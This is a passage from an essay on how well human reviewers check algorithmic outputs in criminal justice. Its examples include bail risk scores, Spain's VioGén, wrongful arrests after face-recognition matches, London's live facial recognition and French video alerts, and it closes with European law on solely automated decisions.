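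*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, found that judges initially released more people but then drifted back to their old habits. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) reported a similarly disappointing result in Virginia, where a score was meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In both states, the tools recommended less imprisonment for many defendants, but imprisonment hardly changed. Statewide averages conceal enormous variation among judges, some of whom nearly always followed the recommendations while others rarely did.

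*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows that recommendations can have a large effect on the bail decision itself. Albright could separate this effect from that of the risk scores because Kentucky judges already had access to the scores before June 2011, when the new law attached a recommendation only to low and moderate ones. Using data from 2011 to 2013, she compared those cases with high-risk cases before and after the change. She also compared cases just below and just above the cut-off for high risk.

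Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to look at them. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though the score gave judges no new information about them.

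Albright's results are compatible with Stevenson's, because hers cover the first two years and measure the kind of bail judges set, while Stevenson followed the policy for longer. Albright attributes her results to recommendations reducing judges' liability. If a judge releases a defendant as recommended and he commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the tool. Villani worried that judges would be afraid to free a prisoner an algorithm had marked as dangerous. In Kentucky, the same fear of blame seems to have helped defendants, because following the recommendation meant releasing them.

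Judges' behavior around elections is further evidence that they respond to blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety. These judges may not have particularly trusted the algorithm, and explaining its error rate would not have removed their reason for following it.

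### Exceptions for some defendants

Overrides can also be unfair even when nobody can say which decisions were wrong. Suppose a tool gives 100 white and 100 black defendants the same moderate score and recommends release for all of them, but judges demand cash bail from 20 of the white defendants and 30 of the black ones. The judges may have a plausible reason in every case, but ten more black defendants than white ones face bail, and an audit of the tool alone would not reveal the disparity.

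Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation and set cash bail for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The gap also grew because judges in whiter counties changed their practice more after the 2011 law. This second cause can operate even if each judge treats similar black and white defendants alike, so a state that looked only for prejudiced judges would miss part of the problem.

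According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that race predicted departures from the score in Virginia sentencing, and that these departures lengthened black defendants' sentences. Judges also departed towards leniency based on age, employment and marriage. Some of these departures may be defensible in a way that departures based on race are not. For example, a score may treat youth as a sign of risk, while a judge may think a young offender less to blame, and at sentencing a judge can take both into account.

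The problem also appeared in an online experiment that Ben Green and Yiling Chen, computer scientists then at Harvard, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). Members of the public read short profiles of real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again. Some of them also saw a risk score. They gave the same tool's advice different weight depending on the defendant's race, raising their estimates more for black defendants and lowering them more for white ones in response to the score.

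The evidence on whether risk scores widen racial gaps is mixed. A review of 21 studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, found little sign that introducing the scores widened these gaps, although the reviewers said few of the studies were good. The Wisconsin trial also found no substantial racial effect. Since one state's results are a poor guide to another's, a court should check its own records for unequal overriding.

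### Automation bias

Automation bias has two forms. In one, a person acts on a wrong output despite having information that contradicts it. In the other, a person misses something because the machine did not report it. In a classic experiment on the second form, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and two colleagues asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems but occasionally failed to. When it failed, they noticed about 59% of the problems, whereas students without an aid noticed about 97%.

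Green and Chen's experiment shows why people may struggle to correct this themselves. Participants who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but less accurate ones than the score alone. Their judgments of how well they and the tool had done bore little relation to actual performance. A reviewer who can't tell a reliable score from an unreliable one has no good basis for deciding when to override it.

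The participants were not judges, and they read profiles instead of meeting anyone. Another experiment suggests that laypeople don't simply defer to an algorithm. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance in courts, and they think it should calm some of the fears about automation bias. They note that the score's influence in Virginia declined over time.

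That conclusion fits American judges, who are independent and used to deciding bail without help, but it may not apply to a police officer who has to complete a form before the end of a shift. The evidence from Spain is more worrying.

### VioGén in Spain

Since 2007, Spanish police have used the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by her partner will be attacked again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software returns a risk level that guides how much protection she receives. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), reprinted from The New York Times, describes the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid. In 2022 an officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions about her, such as whether her husband had used a weapon. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating and sent her home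 without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

Officers can raise the risk level by hand if they think it is too low. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) cites an audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, which found that officers accepted the software's assessment 95% of the time. That figure is old, since the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* traces it to a 2014 study, and the audit had only limited data.

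Spanish officers' 95% agreement with VioGén does not by itself prove automation bias, though people often cite it as proof. The Wisconsin judges agreed with a recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it, and nobody knows how often Spanish officers would have chosen the same risk level as VioGén on their own. If the software were nearly always right, a careful officer would also nearly always agree with it. The useful test is whether the 5% of risk levels that officers changed were the ones that needed changing, but nobody has published an answer.

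Other evidence suggests that officers did not catch most of the serious errors. In a sample of 98 women killed between 2010 and 2022, VioGén had rated 55 at negligible or low risk, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law. Spain's Interior Ministry has said that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm.

The score could still be useful even though 55 of the 98 women killed had been rated negligible or low. Most women receive a low rating, so many victims will come from that group even if each woman in it is much safer than a woman with a high rating. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that in 2021 only one in seven women who asked the police for protection received it. If we assume, for illustration, that the other six in seven were the women rated negligible or low, and that this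 held throughout the period, a woman in that group would have been about a fifth as likely to be killed as a woman rated higher. The true gap in danger was probably wider, because police protection presumably saved some of the women rated higher. Yet more than half the deaths were still in the lower-rated group, where a reviewer would have been most useful but the rating on the screen gave officers no reason to look again.

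Inadequate training may be part of the problem. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few officers had specialist knowledge of such violence and that some relied blindly on the software. Victims' organisations say a low rating makes no sense for any woman who has just gone to the police, because her abuser may treat the report as a challenge. Eticas found that the system gave too little weight to psychological violence, and that among the women who were killed, those without children had systematically received lower scores than mothers. Even a careful officer could not detect this difference in scores by assessing one woman at a time.

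Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025. It abolished the "negligible" risk level, so every woman who makes a report now receives at least a low rating. This removes the most misleading label without requiring officers to override a rating. The change alone does not make officers more likely to question a low rating, and an independent evaluation is needed to show whether the new questions predict violence better.

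### What officers think of predictive software

In interviews, police officers often appear to trust their own judgement more than the software. Alexander Babuta and Marion Oswald interviewed police and other specialists in England and Wales for *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, a 2019 paper published by the Royal United Services Institute. One officer welcomed the fact that colleagues often disagreed with the algorithm, and said the time to worry would be when they stopped. In 2018, Dominik Gerstner evaluated a trial of burglary-forecasting software in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, and found officers divided over whether to accept it.

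Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese give a fuller account in *Criminal Futures* (2021), based on research in German and Swiss police forces. Several of these forces used PRECOBS, a program that forecasts burglaries on the theory that burglars soon return to the same neighbourhood. When a new burglary fits the pattern, the program raises an alert, and an operator at headquarters decides whether to pass it on to patrols. This human in the loop has a real task, since the operator may know, for example, that police have already arrested the burglar, which would make the alert pointless.

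But the operator can check whether a burglary fits the pattern, while a patrol officer who receives the alert sees only a marked area on a map. If he ignores the alert because he thinks he knows his district better, he does so without having found an error in it. He will rarely learn whether he was right, because a quiet night may mean that the patrol deterred a burglar or that no burglar was coming.

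Attitudes are also a poor guide to behaviour. An officer who says he would challenge the software may not notice when he fails to. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), a study of 124 Dutch police officers, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found that officers trusted and followed an AI's recommendation more when it matched what they already thought. Explaining the recommendation did not change their trust.

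A reviewer who accepts whatever confirms his first impression will not catch a mistake he shares with the software, even if he seems independent because he rejects some of its advice, as these officers did. Shared mistakes are likely when the software learned from records that officers like him produced. For example, an officer and a place-based forecast may both overestimate crime in a district because police have always patrolled it heavily. The officer will then approve the forecast with confidence and may regard his agreement as a check on it.

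### Call screeners who caught the errors

The best evidence that reviewers can notice a machine's mistakes comes from child protection, not policing. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. They see a risk score from 1 to 20 calculated from county records. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some of the inputs, so for a time the screeners saw some wrong scores without knowing about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

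The screeners changed their behaviour after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they often sent a social worker to a family whose displayed score was too low. Those visits were often justified. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 and the correct score was higher, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited.

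The screeners' choices also seem to have improved overall. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% before the tool was introduced to 21% afterwards, and the share that led to a link with an existing case rose from 19% to 23%. The share that led to neither fell from 63% to 56%. As in the bail studies, some outcomes are missing, because nobody investigated the families the screeners turned away. Other things in the county may also have changed between the two periods.

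Three things seem to explain why these reviewers did better than most. They spoke to the person who made the report, which gave them information the software lacked. They could see a family's correct history in the county's records even when the software had miscounted it. They were also free to act on what they found, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* emphasises in its summary of the study.

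The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had discretion, but they decided before the defendant appeared and asked almost nothing. Green and Chen's participants had only a short profile to consult. The Spanish officers are the most instructive comparison, because they could usually question the woman and were free to raise her rating. But her answers went into the same form that produced the score, so officers could easily assume that the score already reflected everything she had said. They had no separate record that might have contradicted the score.

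The errors in Allegheny County were also unusually easy to see. The software had misread a family's history, and a screener could find the correct history by opening the file. If the error is in the score's weights, as when a bail tool overrates the risk of every seasonal farm worker, the file will match the inputs on the screen. A screener with the same records, telephone and freedom could then check every entry and still approve the wrong score.

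## Acting on face matches and machine alerts: what reviewers did

Police have arrested the wrong person even after several people had looked at a face match and approved it, although a match seems easier to check than a risk score because the reviewer can compare two photographs side by side. The best-documented cases are from the United States, where lawsuits have forced police to hand over their records.

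### From an image to an arrest

A face search starts with a probe image, often a frame from a security camera. King (2023) explains in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* that the software finds the face, adjusts the picture and converts the features into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this template with that of every photograph in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. The operator sees a list of candidates, highest scores first. Some systems set no minimum score and return a fixed number of candidates, however low they score.

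Each vendor's software scores similarity on its own scale, and a score of 0.98 doesn't mean there is a 98% chance that two photographs show the same person. The right person may be tenth on the list of candidates or missing from it. If the offender has no photograph in the database, every candidate is wrong, but the list looks no different. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) describes a search in Detroit that returned 73 candidates for a woman suspected of a carjacking. At most one of them could be the woman in the video.

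An examiner either picks one candidate and sends the choice to a detective as a lead, or picks none. The detective should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone location records, fingerprints or a receipt, and should ask for an arrest warrant only if that evidence is strong enough.

### How well people compare strangers

Most people can recognise a friend even in a poor photograph, which may make them overconfident about recognising strangers. The ACLU's brief states that human operators make the wrong choice from a candidate list about half the time. The figure goes back to *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), in which David White and three colleagues tested users of a passport-fraud system. Participants compared an applicant's photograph with candidates the software had picked from a passport database, and had to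 say which, if any, was the same person. They made errors in more than half of the trials with adult faces.

Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, so practice alone doesn't seem to help. But specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than either group. The ACLU's figure is therefore fair for ordinary users but too pessimistic for specialists.

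Jonathon Phillips and colleagues reported in 2018 that forensic face examiners were far more accurate than students at judging whether two photographs showed the same person. The best software was as accurate as the best examiners, and combining its results with one examiner's judgements was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. The examiners had three months and their own tools, and they judged the faces without seeing the software's results.

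Police examiners usually see how the software ranks the candidates. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the print was near the top of a computer's list. An examiner influenced by the ranking is no longer giving an independent opinion.

### A lineup built around a match

Detectives often try to confirm a match by showing a witness six photographs, one of the suspect and five of other people, called fillers. The witness's choice is not independent of the match, because the software found the suspect by searching thousands or millions of photographs for somebody who looks like the offender, whereas an officer picked the fillers by hand. If the match is wrong, the witness sees an innocent lookalike beside five people who look less like the offender. "Of course they're going to pick him,"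 Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post.

In an invented example, police hold lineups for 100 suspects, 30 of them guilty, and witnesses pick out 24 of the guilty ones. If the 70 innocent suspects don't especially resemble the offenders, witnesses might pick seven of them, and 24 of the 31 people picked (77%) would be guilty. If a face search chose the 70 because they resemble the offenders, witnesses might pick 42 of them, and only 24 of the 66 people picked (36%) would be guilty, barely more than the 30% among all the suspects.

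The witness and the software both rely on the same resemblance, so the second identification adds little to the first. Using fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does would spread the mistaken choices among them, but would also make a guilty suspect harder to pick out.

According to the ACLU, witnesses chose the false match in all three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests from face searches. These cases don't show how often witnesses make this mistake, since police might never have arrested these people if the witnesses had rejected their photographs. Detroit's police chief conceded in 2023 that going straight from a match to a lineup can taint the result.

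### The arrest of Robert Williams

Robert Williams's arrest was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a face match in the United States, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police made no attempt to investigate for five months, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which presents Williams's side of the case. In March 2019 a detective asked for a face search, and the city's crime intelligence unit passed the request to the Michigan State Police.

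The table combines the complaint with the report by King, a biometrics researcher whom Williams's lawyers hired.

| Who could have stopped the case | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | A poor image and 486 candidate photographs from two programs | Chose Williams, ninth on one list and absent from the other |
| State police supervisor | The probe image and Williams's photograph | Approved the choice within four minutes |
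| Detroit's crime intelligence unit | The examiner's lead | Forwarded it without comparing the faces |
| Shinola's security contractor | The same video, and the knowledge that there was a match | Picked Williams from six photographs |
| A police sergeant | The detective's warrant request | Signed it, although he worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience |
| Prosecutor and magistrate | The warrant request, without the video | Authorised the arrest |

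The examiner had noted that the image was poor and that eight features, including the hairline, ears and jaw, were not visible. There was also reason for doubt because an FBI system returned no candidates, and because the search found only an expired driving licence photograph of Williams even though the state's database also held his current one.

The prosecutor and magistrate reviewed the case and could have refused the warrant, but little of this reached them. The report sent to Detroit left out the similarity score and the other candidates. The detective, Donald Bussa, told the magistrate that face recognition had produced a "hit" and that someone had picked Williams from a lineup. He didn't say that this person had seen the thief only on video.

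Bussa had less excuse, because the report stated in capital letters that it was not probable cause to arrest. Police had received similar warnings in most of the known wrongful arrests, according to the ACLU of Maryland. A detective can learn from such a warning that he needs more evidence, and Bussa seems to have thought that the lineup provided it.

Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. According to the complaint, the arresting officers never asked for an alibi. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft. The next day, two officers investigating other thefts showed him the picture from the store, and he held it beside his face. They could see he was a different man but said they had no authority to release him, and he spent about eight more hours in jail.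 Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

Officers caught the mistake within seconds by comparing the picture with the man, but this was 15 months after the theft, and they couldn't act on what they found.

### Detroit's new rules

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to change its procedures, without admitting liability. The terms are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The main rules are these:

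- Police may run a face search only on a still image, and only when investigating a serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion.
- A match and a lineup identification together are not enough for an arrest. Police also need other reliable, independent evidence.
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that such evidence points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the offender in person.
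- The officer running the lineup must not know which photograph shows the suspect, and must not tell the witness about the face search.
- The examiner's report must describe any faults in the probe image and state how many candidates the search returned. It must also give the dates of any other photographs of the chosen person in the database. The report goes to the prosecutor with the warrant request.
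- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve the lead, and two commanders must approve any arrest that follows.

The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Detroit also promised to audit its arrests from face searches going back to 2017 and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

The rules about evidence and disclosure probably matter more than the extra approvals, because Williams's case already had plenty of approvals. Under the new rules, the detective would have needed evidence such as a phone record or a fingerprint, and the magistrate would have known how bad the image was. But a watch theft would no longer qualify for a face search.

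Detroit police ran only nine of these searches in one year after the settlement, Biometric Update reports. All nine were for Black men, and only one produced a lead. The police department attributes the drop in searches to the stricter rules, according to BridgeDetroit. Nine searches are too few to tell whether the reviewers have improved. The rules may prevent wrongful arrests mainly by preventing searches, which would still protect people like Williams but might leave some crimes unsolved.

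American law does not clearly require this much. The carjacking search with 73 candidates led Detroit police to Porcha Woodruff, whom they arrested in February 2023 when she was eight months pregnant. The only other evidence was that the victim had picked her photograph from a lineup. In August 2025, federal judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the detective because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, according to Michigan Public (2025). The lawyer said he would appeal. Under this ruling, a detective may be able to rely on the kind of lineup that Detroit has since banned.

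### Arrests without other evidence

Other departments acted much as Detroit's did. The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

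That is nearly two-thirds of the departments with usable records, but it isn't the share of arrests that were improper, and some of the people arrested were guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of the suspects pleaded guilty. Departments that keep and share good records may also differ from those that don't.

The Post counted eight people whom police wrongly arrested after a face match. One was Christopher Gatlin, arrested in St. Louis in August 2021 for an assault on a security guard. The guard had a brain injury and told officers he remembered very little. On the body camera video of the lineup, he discards Gatlin's photograph and points to another man. A detective then encourages him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and he chooses Gatlin. A judge who watched the video in February 2024 immediately threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped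 the charges the next month. By then Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail.

In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery in 2019 although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Jason Vernau's case shows that even a correct match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Miami police accused him of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after identifying him on a bank's video. He was the man on the video, but he had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500, so a more careful comparison of the faces would not have caught the error. His lawyer says that police never checked the time of the transaction or his bank accounts.

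In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face search and a lineup, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In July 2025 officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after a face search by Fargo police. She spent more than five months in jail before her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time. Detectives can check evidence such as height and bank records before an arrest.

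The ACLU of Georgia now lists at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States. Nobody knows how many cases are missing from the list, which is short for a technology that thousands of departments may use. According to the Post, police rarely disclose that they used the software, and Gatlin's arrest complaint stated only that he "has been identified".

### Live facial recognition in London

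With live facial recognition, reviewers have only a few seconds to assess a match, while Michigan's examiners had days to study a photograph. Police put cameras in a public place and use software to compare each passing face with a watchlist of wanted people. If the similarity score passes a threshold, the software sends an alert, and officers have to decide whether to stop the person before he walks away.

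Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early facial recognition trials and published a report in 2019. They analysed 42 alerts. Officers judged 16 not credible and decided to act on the other 26, but lost four of the people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched and eight correctly matched. Human review removed some doubtful alerts, but nearly two in three stops were still mistakes. Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening, and officers on the street sometimes acted before colleagues in the control room had finished assessing the match.

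The Met's later figures are far better. Its annual report for the year to September 2025 lists 3,147,436 faces scanned, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. The Met counted ten of the alerts as false. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, though the Met argued that ten cases were too few to show bias.

Ten false alerts amount to about 0.0003% of faces scanned (one in 315,000) but about 0.5% of alerts (one in 208). The first rate is roughly an innocent passer-by's risk of a false alert on each walk past the cameras. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the second. In 2019 the Met preferred the first measure and put its error rate at 0.1%, while Fussey and Murray pointed out that only eight of the 42 alerts had proved correct.

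As in the earlier example of 10,000 people, the rate per alert also depends on the base rate, which is the share of passers-by who are wanted. Suppose the Met scanned another three million faces in a place where only 20 people on the watchlist walked past, and the software recognised all of them. There would again be about ten false alerts, and the rate per face would hardly change, but ten of the 30 alerts would be wrong. A force that uses the same cameras in a quiet market town therefore cannot assume that its rate per alert would be close to the Met's 0.5%. Neither rate counts the wanted people the software missed.

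Much of the improvement since 2019 seems to come from better software and a stricter threshold, given how few false alerts now reach an officer. But an officer who has seen 200 correct alerts in a row may not believe the next person who says there has been a mistake.

Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson, who works with young people to prevent knife crime, near London Bridge in February 2024 after a facial recognition alert. By his account, they told him he was a wanted man, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, then let him go after about 20 minutes when he showed them a copy of his passport. The officers checked the match, but they expected Thompson to disprove it. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026. Their challenge mainly concerned how much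 freedom the force's policy gave officers over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, not how officers should check an alert.

British police also run face searches after an event, and some officers can photograph a person in the street and search for a match immediately. Both methods produce a list of candidates, according to an October 2025 test report from the National Physical Laboratory. An officer using either method therefore has to choose between lookalikes, as the Michigan examiner did.

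### A snack packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside after football practice. He had been eating crisps and had the crumpled packet in his pocket. Omnilert software, which searches the school's camera feeds for weapons, flagged the packet as a possible gun. Police arrived, ordered him to his knees at gunpoint, handcuffed him and found only the packet.

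According to the principal's letter to parents, the school system's security department had already reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. But the principal didn't realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. The review was correct, but it did not stop the people who were acting on the original alert.

Omnilert said its process had worked as intended, since its product flags a possible threat and leaves people to verify it. This is the division of blame that Elish compares to a crumple zone. The principal bears some responsibility. But if the system let her pass on an alert without showing that it had been cancelled, so does whoever designed that procedure, because a reviewer's cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert.

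### A football match that never took place

AI-generated text can also lead police to act on an error. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on advice from West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence included trouble at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that was never played.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a committee of MPs that his force did not use AI and blamed an internet search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's work. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days.

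Nobody effectively reviewed the machine's output in this case. Anyone could have checked the fixture in a minute, but the claim fitted what the force already believed. In the file it looked like any other piece of intelligence, so the safety group couldn't know that it needed special scrutiny. Even Guildford, who had to answer for the document, did not know where the claim had come from. The claim was one of several errors, so removing it might not have changed the decision.

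### Video alerts in France

France has tested a more cautious kind of alert. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed software to search camera feeds for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, fires, weapons and unusual crowd movements. The law banned face recognition in these systems and required human oversight.

An evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of France's highest administrative court, reported in January 2025 that the software was fairly good at detecting people who entered closed areas or moved against the flow, but much worse at detecting fires and falls. At the railway company SNCF, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects. About 62% were false, and staff found only 21 worth acting on.

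Reviewers here did what the law expected of them. They could look at the video, see that the object was a bin or that a suitcase's owner was standing nearby, and take no action. The false alerts took up their time and attention, but a false alert about a suitcase didn't send police to anyone's home. An alert about a weapon would be harder to dismiss, as the Baltimore County case shows, because people could die if reviewers waited for a second look and the gun were real.

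The experiment ended in March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it to 2027, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April because it had too little to do with the rest of the transport security bill. The government then used its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics to propose extending the experiment to the end of 2027. The committee's mixed results could justify more testing, but they give little support for using all eight kinds of alert. An operator who has to dismiss more than nine out of ten luggage alerts has less time to watch for the events that the software detects well.

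## When the law counts a decision as made by a machine alone

Many laws on automated decisions apply only when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. Few lawyers would say that a machine alone decided to arrest Robert Williams, because several people handled his case before police arrested him. If an officer's part in a decision counts as human involvement, the suspect loses whatever protection those laws offer. Otherwise, the decision may be illegal, or the police may owe the suspect information and a chance to respond.

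### France's rule of 1978

France had such a rule long before police used risk scores produced by machine learning. Article 2 of its 1978 data-protection law, as the Sénat printed it, provides that no court decision involving an assessment of human conduct may be based on automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality. Under the same article, administrative and private decisions may not be based *solely* on such processing. An official could therefore consult a profile along with other material, but a judge could not base a decision on one at all.

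Parliament reworded the rule in 2018 while adapting the law to new European legislation. *Amendement N° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) proposed a version that refers to processing meant to evaluate "certain aspects of the personality" but keeps the stricter standard for courts. For police and criminal justice, the rule is now in Article 95 of the 1978 law.

Suppose a French judge jails Marc before trial and writes that his 22% risk of a new arrest was one of her reasons. On a literal reading, she has broken the law, even if she also spent an hour with his file. The law is less clear if the score is in the file but she doesn't mention it, because the text doesn't specify how much influence makes a score a "basis" for a decision. The rule for courts also covers only assessments of personality, so it allows a judge to rely on a face match, which doesn't assess personality.

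### The European rule for police

In 2016 the European Union adopted two data-protection laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public bodies, and the Law Enforcement Directive applies to police and other criminal justice authorities. Article 11 of the Directive requires every member state to prohibit a decision about a person if it meets both of these conditions:

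- It is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as his behaviour or movements.
- It has an adverse legal effect on him or significantly affects him.

A state can still authorise such decisions by law if it provides appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention by the responsible authority. The Directive sets stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, or biometric data that identifies someone. It also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on such data.

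The exception in Article 11 is wide. A parliament could let software suspend driving licences on suspicion of drug offences, provided that drivers could ask for a person to review the case. That review might happen weeks after a driver lost her licence, and only if she asked for it. So Article 11 doesn't guarantee that a human decides before the state acts.

The Directive also does not define "solely". Regulators have rejected a literal reading of the same word in the GDPR. Applied to the Directive, that reading would let a police force avoid the ban by having someone click "approve". According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), European regulators and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) have advised that reviewers must check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

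### When the score is the decision

Under the GDPR, a score can count as the decision, even if a person acts on it later. The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

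In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally would not have the details to do so. The court added that the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, so the prohibition applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

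This rule can be expensive to break. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links it to an €825 million fine against Uber.

The SCHUFA judgment interprets the GDPR, so it doesn't directly bind police acting under the Directive. I think it should still apply to them, because the Court began with the broad ordinary meaning of the word "decision", which doesn't depend on who calculates the score. Article 11 of the Directive also uses almost the same words as the GDPR provision, and a police force could raise SCHUFA's defence that the software only advises and an officer decides. But part of the Court's reasoning is harder to transfer. The Court wanted to protect the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the Directive's right of access doesn't mention the logic.

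Even then, someone would have to show that police draw strongly on the score. If a force stops 97 of every 100 drivers its software flags, the flag looks much like SCHUFA's score, but it would be harder to call the flag a decision if the force stopped only 30. The Court set no percentage, and a commentary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, notes that the meaning of "draws strongly" remains open. As the Wisconsin trial showed, a high rate of agreement isn't enough by itself to establish strong reliance, because officers might have stopped most of the same drivers without the software. De Cooman lists the definition of a decision in multi-stage profiling among the controversies legal scholars have debated in light of SCHUFA.

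### A review of every passenger match

European law on air passengers goes further and requires human review. Airlines send booking data to a police unit in each member state, which checks it against databases and preset criteria, such as a combination of route and payment method thought typical of smugglers. A person must then review each positive match individually "by non-automated means", as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

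The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the system, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld it but interpreted it narrowly. Human review had already proved necessary. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the judges recalled that five out of six people flagged by the analysis had been false positives, a precision of about 17%, close to the 14% in the 10,000-person example. The figure is known only because people checked the matches and rejected most of them.

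The Court also required member states to set clear, precise and objective criteria that enable staff to verify a match, as the legal commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* points out. Staff must check whether the passenger might really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software is discriminating. When the reviewer and the software disagree, police should prefer the reviewer's result. Passengers must also be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court.

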